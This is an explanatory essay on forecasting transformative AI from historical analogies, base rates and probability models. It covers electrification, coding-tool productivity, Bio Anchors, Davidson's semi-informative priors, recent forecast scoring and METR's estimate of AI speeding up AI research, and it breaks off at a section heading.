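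Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection to an earlier version, in which AI helped with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. They added that a PC was expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot cheaply or for free. Someone who bought a PC in 1984 probably planned to use it a lot, whereas someone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe counts as a user of generative AI. They think AI adoption may even have been much slower than PC adoption, depending on the measure. To settle that, researchers would need to know how many hours people spent at their PCs in the early 1980s.

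More recent surveys show the same gap between trying AI and relying on it. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of Americans were using generative AI by May 2026. Nearly 90% of those users used it every week, but only a quarter, or about 15% of the population, used it every day. One survey of use at work found a decline, while two others found growth towards 50%.

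*Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* reports a polling firm's calculation that AI has spread about twice as fast as television did in the 1950s. But the calculation counts anyone who used an AI tool at least once in the past month, whereas a family in the 1950s had to buy a television set. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) have since turned to measuring how workers use AI in their jobs, which is more relevant to forecasting economic effects.

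### Why AI might spread faster

AI had a head start because people already owned most of what they needed to use it. The Decoder, a technology news site, attributes its steep adoption curve to existing digital infrastructure and greater familiarity with technology. Power companies had to build generating stations and run wires to a factory before it could buy electricity from them, while ChatGPT worked on existing phones, computers and networks. AI's falling prices have removed another obstacle. But these advantages mainly speed up the first stage of adoption, the equivalent of replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor, rather than the later reorganization of work around the technology.

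AI might also help companies make the changes needed to use it, which electric motors could not do. An AI system can write the code that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and answer the staff's questions about them. A more capable system might require few changes. If it could do a whole job using the same software and written instructions as a person, adopting it would be more like hiring someone, which takes companies weeks, than rebuilding a factory. It would still have to learn whatever nobody had written down, but new employees usually do that in months.

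The central disagreement about how useful the history of electrification is for forecasting AI is probably whether AI will remain a tool or become more like a worker. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to remain a tool that people have to fit into their organisations. If it becomes more like a worker, the decades that factories took to adopt electricity are a poor guide to how quickly AI will be adopted.

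### More code, slightly more software

Software development is a good source of evidence because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar one who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier.

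The study looked at the combined effect of three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task on their own.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes ready for review) | 2.5 |
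| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues then checked four large app marketplaces. Most had more new apps from mid-2025 onwards, but total use of new apps didn't increase in any of them. The data can't show whether the extra apps weren't very good or people hadn't found them yet.

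Their explanation is that people still have to review, test and release the code, and AI's output is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A simplified version with two equally important inputs, code and human effort, shows what that implies:

output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

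If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by 2.8 raises it by 24%, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Once code is plentiful, getting much more software requires speeding up the human part.

AI autocomplete alone raised software releases by 10%, and the first kind of agent raised them by another 20%. In Eastwood's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers predict that better AI will deal with more of the bottlenecks. Demirer also suggests using smaller teams and moving people to later stages of the work, which are the software equivalent of changing a factory's layout.

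The study leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI helps most, and it has no direct measure of quality. If each release now contains more or better features, the 30% figure is too low. Software is also the field where AI is most advanced, so the effects in other fields could be smaller.

### Three dates

A forecast that "AI will do legal work by 2035" could refer to the year when a system can first do it, when most law firms use one, or when the country gets noticeably more legal work done for the same effort. Here are the three dates for factory motors and generative AI.

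| | Electric motors in US factories | Generative AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A usable product exists | 1883 | 2022 |
| Use is common | About 1919, at half of factory power | By May 2026, if any use counts |
| Productivity surges | 1919–29 | Still open |

The middle row is the hardest to interpret. Generative AI in late 2024 was nearly as far along as factory motors were in 1919 when measured by the share of people who had ever used it, but closer to where motors were in 1899 when measured by the share of work hours. Motors took 20 years from that point to reach half of factory power. At the same pace, AI would reach half of all work hours in about 2044, while a forecaster who counted any use would conclude that it had already passed the halfway mark. The choice of measure alone moves the forecast by about two decades, although work hours and horsepower are different things and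 David's warning about copying one technology's path also applies here.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so forecasting it usually requires the last of the three dates, when a technology is widely adopted. But some effects don't depend on wide adoption. The atomic bomb changed the course of a war within weeks of its first test, when only one country had it and only a few bombs existed. An AI system that sped up AI research could likewise have large effects while only one laboratory was using it.

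## How forecasts based on history have turned out

Hindcasts of cost curves suggest that a long price record is a useful guide to later prices. Analogies and base rates are harder to test, because people often use them to predict events that happen only once. Researchers have tested them mainly on disputes and building projects, where there are many finished cases. For new technologies, the evidence is a few old forecasts that were later scored.

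### Analogies in eight disputes

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts to predict how eight real disputes would end and gave them three to six possible endings for each. In one dispute, artists had occupied a gallery to demand money from the government. In another, two countries had moved troops to their shared border because of a new dam. The researchers disguised the disputes that were already over. The final version of the study, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), had the same main results.

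Some experts picked one of the possible endings. Others listed similar disputes they knew about, rated how similar each was, and noted which ending its outcome matched. The researchers then used the ending of the most similar dispute as the forecast, whatever the expert expected.

| Source of the forecast | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | – | 28% |
| Experts without analogies | 106 | 32% |
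| Experts with analogies | 97 | 46% |
| – with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| – with two or more | 44 | 56% |
| – with two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Firsthand knowledge of a similar case helped, but general experience didn't. Relative to chance, experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less. Experts also made poor use of their own analogies. In 22 cases they predicted an ending that their analogies didn't support. They were right in 25% of those cases, while the researchers' rule would have been right in 45%.

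Part of the improvement may come from differences between the experts who could think of an analogy and those who couldn't. The group without analogies includes 44 forecasts from experts who tried the method but couldn't think of a similar dispute. Moving these forecasts to the other group gives an accuracy of roughly 42% for everyone who tried the method and 31% for everyone else, so most of the improvement remains. But eight disputes is a small sample, and the experts who knew several similar cases may have been better informed in other ways.

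Analogies were less accurate than role-playing in Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. Forecasts based on analogies were right 45% of the time, while those based on having people act out the two sides were right 62% of the time.

The possible endings had no dates, so the experiment tested whether analogies can predict what will happen but did not test whether they can predict when, which is mostly what forecasters of transformative AI want to know. The analogies that worked best came from first-hand experience, and nobody alive has first-hand experience of the industrial revolution.

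### Base rates in construction

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about working with a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' estimates of how long it would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He realised that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

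Kahneman and his colleagues call an estimate based on a project's own details the inside view, and an estimate based on the results of similar projects the outside view. The expert already knew about the other teams when he made his first guess but did not use that knowledge.

Reference class forecasting is a formal version of the outside view. A planner collects similar finished projects, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and adjusts the new estimate to match. Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, found that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. These errors had not shrunk in 70 years. He blames optimism and deliberate understatement by people who want their projects approved. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), the method was first used in practice in 2004, for a proposed tram line in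 Edinburgh.

The best evidence that the method works comes from *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), which evaluated British and American projects. The average overrun in Britain fell from 38% to 5% after the government made the method compulsory. British projects beat their target rate for finishing within budget by 12%, while American projects, which didn't use the method, missed it by 17%. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the original records of the earlier projects no longer existed, so Park had to use the average from a Treasury review of large public projects.

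A smaller overrun also doesn't mean that building became cheaper. If planners estimate £100 million for a project that will cost £138 million, adding 31% to the budget in advance cuts the overrun from 38% to about 5%. The forecast is better, but the project still costs £138 million. Park notes a risk that planners will start with lower estimates because they expect the adjustment, or that builders will spend the extra money because it is in the budget.

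A project that uses the method can still go wrong for other reasons. The British government used it to set the risk budget for HS2, a high-speed railway that ran into serious trouble. In *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable?*, the Institution of Civil Engineers attributes the trouble to other causes, including unclear goals and too little preparation before construction.

This method suits railways because planners can compare the estimated and final costs of many past projects. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past. Most construction projects are new to the people planning them but use familiar technology. For transformative AI, the closest precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and neither has an initial estimate to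 compare with the result.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later had eight judges score the list and published the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). About 45% of the forecasts were right. The success rate was about 80% in computers and communications and 50% or less in each of the other eight fields.

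Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, lists the best and worst of those forecasts. Judges gave high marks to the forecasts of widespread computer use in business and satellite broadcasts received at home, and low marks to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have been very overconfident. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind the list. They may have meant only that most items were likely, without expecting more than 90 of them to come true. But they gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds of about 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser argues that they must therefore have put the chances for the main list above 83%.

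In this case, relying on history seems to have caused many of the errors. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that anyone who extended the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicines from 1966 would have expected far more than happened, and that the Hudson Institute did this. Electronics was the one area where the past pace would have led people to expect too little. That may be why the computing forecasts did so well, since a forecast that something will exist by 2000 still comes true if it arrives early.

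#### Vague forecasts

The 45% depends on how the judges interpreted the forecasts. They scored each one on a five-point scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 2 meaning "Okay" and 3 meaning "Not Yet", and a forecast counted as right if its average score was 2 or lower. This rule can be strict, since a forecast that got a 2 from seven judges and a 3 from one would average 2.125 and count as wrong.

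The judges differed greatly in how many of the innovations they thought had happened. They mostly agreed about satellite broadcasts, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", a forecast so vague that whether it came true depends on what counts as new.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the same problem in other collections of old forecasts. One forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which is easy to check against the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. Another, from 1964, predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If that meant something like the internet, whether it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. The forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, and nobody had collected simple guesses from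 other people at the time for comparison. Without those guesses, it is hard to tell whether a success rate of 45% is impressive, because that depends on how hard the questions were.

When futurists score themselves, the results tend to look better. The futurist Hines reports success rates of about 67% for his own group and 78% for Kurzweil, by Kurzweil's own count. These figures aren't directly comparable with Albright's, because the questions were different and the forecasters graded themselves. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, scored several futurists independently and found that those who applied a few big ideas to every subject, without knowing much about it, generally did poorly, even when the ideas were correct.

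Forecasts with stated probabilities are easier to learn from, but few look decades ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did. However, the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and AI has been changing quickly.

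### Experts who were wrong about flight and nuclear energy

Many people distrust expert forecasts because of a few famous failures. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, both use the same three:

- In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Almost immediately, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.
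- In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". He produced one himself in 1942.
- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in 1903.

Ord uses these cases to argue that we shouldn't put much trust in leading experts who confidently say a technology is impossible or far away. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about AI as capable as people, which he thinks could be close even if most researchers feel it isn't.

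The researcher Michael Aird agrees with much of this but thinks the cases are less clear than they look. Szilard had his idea because Rutherford's remark annoyed him, so the timing was less of a coincidence than it seems. Rutherford may also have been trying to draw attention away from a dangerous possibility. When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said ten per cent, and events with a ten per cent chance sometimes happen. Wright made his forecast privately and recalled it publicly in 1908, after he had become famous for proving it wrong.

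Some readers found Aird's essay unconvincing. Fermi may have had a sensible number in mind, but the word "remote" alone would have badly misled listeners. Even a ten per cent estimate means he thought a chain reaction was unlikely three years before he achieved one, which suggests that important information was still missing.

Aird also objects to how the cases were chosen. Suppose experts have confidently dismissed 1,000 proposed technologies. If they were right 99% of the time, they made 10 mistakes, and if they were right half the time, they made 500. A writer looking for three good stories about mistaken experts could find them either way. Correct dismissals make duller stories, so few people retell them. For example, anyone who said in 1967 that humans would not be hibernating by 2000 was right.

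Three cases are enough to show that a confident denial can be wrong, and sometimes Ord and Yudkowsky claim only that. The cases can't show how often such denials are wrong. One reader suggested checking how many of the discontinuities collected by AI Impacts had surprised experts at the time. That sample would also be biased, towards sudden change, but at least nobody picked its cases because an expert had been wrong about them.

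### Early forecasts of AI

AI has its own history of failed forecasts, mostly in the opposite direction. Muehlhauser (2016) found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would surpass human intelligence by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

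Some of the most famous quotations are misleading. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but he also expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

Experts at the time were also more divided than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. So nearly three in five expected it by 2022, which was too early.

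The early AI optimists seem to have gone wrong by underestimating how hard the problem was, not by comparing AI with earlier inventions. Some thought that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Others expected to find out within a few years how people think.

This record gives little support to the later argument that AI forecasts have always been too optimistic and that we should therefore expect the same of new ones. Muehlhauser found that the second wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was mostly about narrow commercial software, which leaves only one clear period of hype about human-level AI. The best-known collection of individual AI forecasts also isn't very diverse, since about 70% of it comes from three groups of people.

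### What went wrong with Bio Anchors

Bio Anchors is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that tried to predict when AI would become as capable as people. It estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with the human brain and other biological benchmarks. It then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. The forecast centred on the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, concludes that most of Cotra's Bio Anchors report has held up well. The report's main error was its estimate of how fast researchers would find more efficient training methods. The table compares the yearly growth Cotra expected with the actual growth. The first forecast figure is implied by the other two.

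| Yearly growth | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| The two combined | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the gap between the combined figures comes from training methods. Errors in a growth rate add up quickly. A trillion-fold increase in available computation would take about 22 years at the forecast rate and 12 at the actual one. Tom Davidson's later model of the same kind gives a date of 2030 when run with the measured rates.

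Cotra's estimate for training methods came mainly from one study of six image-recognition systems. Over seven years, the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement in efficiency each year. She lowered this to 1.3-fold because she thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower than on a narrow task. Her adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error. The rest came from the historical record. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 system was an easy task. The price of reaching a high benchmark score has also fallen much faster than the price of reaching a low one.

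Cotra relied on a short and unrepresentative period of history. She warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Using a range of plausible rates instead of a single number would have given more weight to early dates.

The review can compare her growth rates with real data, but her date only with newer forecasts. Human-level AI might still take longer than the corrected model predicts if it needs more than additional computation and better training methods.

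### Forecasts since 2025

Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

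| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
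| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that an early rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the score to keep rising by two points at a time will greatly underestimate later gains.

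Only the first of these errors came from relying on history. Giving weight to the longer record is normally sensible, and it would have worked if the faster pace had been a temporary burst. The second error came from misreading the trend. On mathematics, Todd also thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. That judgement was about how AI works and had little to do with past inventions.

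Not every group of forecasters consistently underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's forecast of 32% for a year later was lower than the survey's median for 2025. The survey's median was also about right for a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low for a test of hacking skills.

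The five forecasts in Todd's table are also closer to one test than to five. If AI improves faster than people expect for a year and a half, almost every forecast about it will be too low at the same time. A slowdown could have made the same people look too optimistic.

Most of the errors were about what AI systems can do or how much money they earn. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Of the outcomes forecast, these effects are the closest to the definition of transformative AI, but 18 months is too short to test forecasts about them. Factory owners had been buying electric motors for more than thirty years before productivity surged.

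Eighteen months is also too short a period to show how long the fast pace will last. Someone scoring spaceflight forecasts in July 1969 would probably have concluded that the sceptics had expected too little, but crewed exploration stalled soon afterwards.

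## Probability models that date transformative AI from past inventions

A probability model estimates the chance that transformative AI will arrive in each coming year. The simplest models treat each past year of AI research as a trial that could have succeeded but did not. A forecaster who just takes the 31 years between Goddard's first rocket and Sputnik and adds them to a start date for AI gets a single year, with no estimate of how likely it is.

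### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day, and that at the outset every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. The result is his rule of succession:

chance of success on the next trial = (successes so far + 1) / (trials so far + 2)

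After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4/5, as if the observer had begun with two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. If the count starts with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, there have been seventy years without success, and the chance of AGI next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. A forecast of transformative AI would have to add some time for implementation after AGI is developed.

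Davidson thinks such figures are much too high. In 1956 the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which should not matter. The chance within the first ten years is 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials.

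### A lower starting chance

Davidson's alternative lets the forecaster choose p, the chance of success on the first trial. After n failed trials,

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (n + 1/p)

Laplace's rule is the case where p, the chance of success on the first trial, is 1/2. Setting p to 1/300 is equivalent to starting with 300 imaginary trials, one of which succeeded. Adding 70 real years of failure makes 370 trials, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/370, or about 0.27%. After n failures, the chance of success within the next k trials is k / (n + 1/p + k − 1).

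Here are the results for three values of p and two start dates, 1956 and the image-labelling result of 2012.

| First-trial chance (p) | Clock starts | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years | Chance reaches 50% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1956 | 1.4% | 12% | 2097 |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2012 | 6.3% | 40% | 2041 |
| 1/100 | 1956 | 0.59% | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1/100 | 2012 | 0.88% | 8.1% | 2139 |
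| 1/300 | 1956 | 0.27% | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1/300 | 2012 | 0.32% | 3.1% | 2339 |

Under Laplace's rule, moving the start from 1956 to 2012 makes success next year more than four times as likely. With p at 1/300, the same move raises the chance by less than a fifth, because 56 extra failures add little to 300 imaginary trials. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would make more difference because it adds almost 7,000 failed years. Davidson argues that those years should count for less because technology advanced so slowly for most of that time. When he weights each year by the progress made in it, he gets between about 140 and 220 trials before 1956, and his estimate for p = 1/300 falls by only about a third.

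The forecaster also has to decide how quickly failures should lower the estimate. Davidson controls this with the number of imaginary successes, which is one in the formula above. If the chance starts at 1/100, fifty failures lower it to 1/150 with one imaginary success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. He finds one imaginary success the most reasonable choice, but has no data to settle it.

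### Choosing the starting chance from history

The choice of p matters most, and it is where past inventions come in. Davidson used four reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial chance | His view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
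| Transformative technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten such efforts, few of which will succeed in a decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter version | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two, assumed | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How long mathematicians took to resolve them | About 1/170 | Least informative |

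Taken at face value, the 75-year median would give p = 1/76, since a first-trial chance of 1/N means a 50% chance of success within N − 1 trials. But all eleven cases were successes, so the list has survivorship bias. He tries to correct for this with a cautious estimate of 1/300, which implies that it takes 299 years of effort to reach a 50% chance of success. How much to correct is a judgement, because nobody has a matching list of ambitious research goals that scientists failed to reach.

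Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He considers mathematical conjectures, the class with the best data, the least similar to AGI.

### Research effort and computing power as trials

Counting each calendar year as one trial is odd when the field is growing. A few dozen people worked on AI in 1960, and many thousands do now. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, and as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

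If a field's total researcher-years grow by 4.3% a year, which Davidson took as typical for research, the field completes about 4.2 such trials a year. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, which gives 10.5 trials a year. Computing power was growing even faster. The table shows his estimates, made with data up to 2020, of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with the clock starting in 2000 |
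|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

His overall estimate, which also gave 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He said that anyone who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should lower the 8% to 4.6%. No AGI appeared by then, so the lower number now applies.

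The estimate fell even though AI improved faster than most forecasters expected between 2020 and 2025, which shows a serious limitation of the model. It only considers whether AGI exists, so a year in which AI systems learn to do a great deal of useful work counts as a failure, just like a year with no progress. Davidson deliberately left out all other evidence about AI's abilities because he wanted a starting point that people could then adjust, and he said that evidence about how close AGI is might be the most important they have.

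Real research also differs from a series of identical lottery draws, which is how Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the model. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1977, because researchers had to solve many other problems first. Davidson tested a version in which AGI needs several separate achievements. The yearly chance then starts near zero and exceeds the simpler model's after 25 to 50 years. If both versions give the same chance of success in the first century, his estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. The change is small because the model includes no information about how many achievements were still missing in 2020, which might have been one or ninety.

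Davidson suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important later in the century, but left that for future work. Without such a test, nobody knows whether events that the method gives an 8% chance happen about 8% of the time.

### The reference class problem

The choice among Davidson's four classes is an example of a long-standing problem in philosophy. Any single case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome can be different in each. Hans Reichenbach, who held that a probability is a frequency within a class of events, discussed the problem in *The Theory of Probability* (1949).

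Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a 60-year-old man who smokes and swims every day will live to 80. In made-up figures, 55% of men his age do, compared with 35% of the smokers and 70% of the daily swimmers. He belongs to all three groups. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, such as smokers who swim. But the insurer may have records for only six such men, and if it keeps adding details, the class will eventually contain only this man.

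AI has the same difficulty, with far fewer records.

| AI as | Past cases | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A software product | Brooks's 20 years or more from a well-engineered product to mass adoption | Mass adoption in 2042 or later, counting from ChatGPT |
| A general-purpose technology, which many industries use and build on | 36 to 46 years from the first factory motor to the productivity surge | A productivity surge in 2058–68, counting from ChatGPT |
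| An ambitious research goal | Davidson's median of 75 years | AGI in about 2031, counting from 1956 |
| A new mode of economic growth | Farming and industry, two cases in some 12,000 years | A chance of about 0.02% a year |

All four descriptions of AI are reasonable. The forecasts are partly for different events, but this too results from the classification, since someone who thinks of AI as a product will naturally ask when people will adopt it. Even a single class can give very different numbers. Davidson's upper limit of 1/130 assumes two transformative events, as the last row does, but he counted technological progress instead of years, and his limit is about 46 times the rate in the table.

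Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that forecasters can't avoid the problem by treating their probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies, because versions of it arise there too. They still have to decide which features of a case should guide the belief. Davidson, who says his probabilities are degrees of belief, made that decision by judgement when he weighed his four classes, having found no formula useful.

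Reichenbach's advice is hard to follow for AI because a class of technologies that are software, have uses in most industries and help with scientific research might contain only AI.

### What people mean by the outside view

Kahneman's outside view was an estimate based on the results of similar projects (a reference class), but by 2021 people discussing AI used the phrase much more loosely. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, listed the uses he had heard, including extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias by gut feeling, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

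Kokotajlo objects that people give these other methods the credibility that reference class forecasting earned on projects such as railways. Someone who says AGI is unlikely "on the outside view" may have no past cases in mind. Kokotajlo quotes a person who argued that the outside view is the only way to understand an AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. He thinks this is backwards, since the method works best when there are many past examples to count.

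He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the actual method. He did not object to reference classes, and gave Davidson's four as an example of proper use of the term. A reviewer of the essay replied that people also misuse the word "truth", which is no reason to stop using it. Another reader still found it helpful to distinguish arguments based on patterns, such as a trend in world output, from arguments about mechanisms, such as what a larger language model could learn.

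The best reason to start from base rates is that people with detailed knowledge of a project often forget to ask how similar projects went. Early AI research is a good example. With p at 1/300 and a start in 1956, Davidson's formula would have given AGI about a 5% chance of arriving by 1978, the date I. J. Good guessed in 1962. The comparison is unfair because Davidson chose his numbers in 2021, knowing that more than sixty years of research had not produced AGI. But his formula doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence, so it avoids the kind of theory that misled the early optimists.

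An explicit base rate is also easier to criticise than an impression. Anyone who disagrees with Davidson's 8% can adjust p or remove a reference class and see how the answer changes.

### Is AI an exception?

People who argue from history, such as Brooks, often say that enthusiasts for every new technology thought theirs was different. Most were wrong about how soon their technology would change the world, so the claim that AI is an exception needs better support than excitement about AI.

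The claim can also become impossible to test. If someone points out that power stations take years to build, a believer can reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around the delay, and can say the same about any other obstacle. Failures of today's systems don't count against the claim either, because it is about future systems. People who start with different opinions can then look at the same evidence for years without coming any closer to agreement.

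The other side argues more specifically that no earlier invention did the research that improved it. People still had to come up with the ideas, even when a technology helped to improve itself. Steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that supplied their fuel, and engineers use computers to design computer chips. But if an AI system can suggest an improvement to its own design, write the code and run the experiment, progress no longer depends only on how many researchers a company can hire.

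This version can be tested. If AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, then AI should be improving faster than the growth in staff and computing power can explain.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

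That figure comes mainly from a combined benchmark index, which grew at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this ratio may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

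METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, so if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training.

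Outsiders can't check much of this, because the published version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

#### How much faster researchers would have to work

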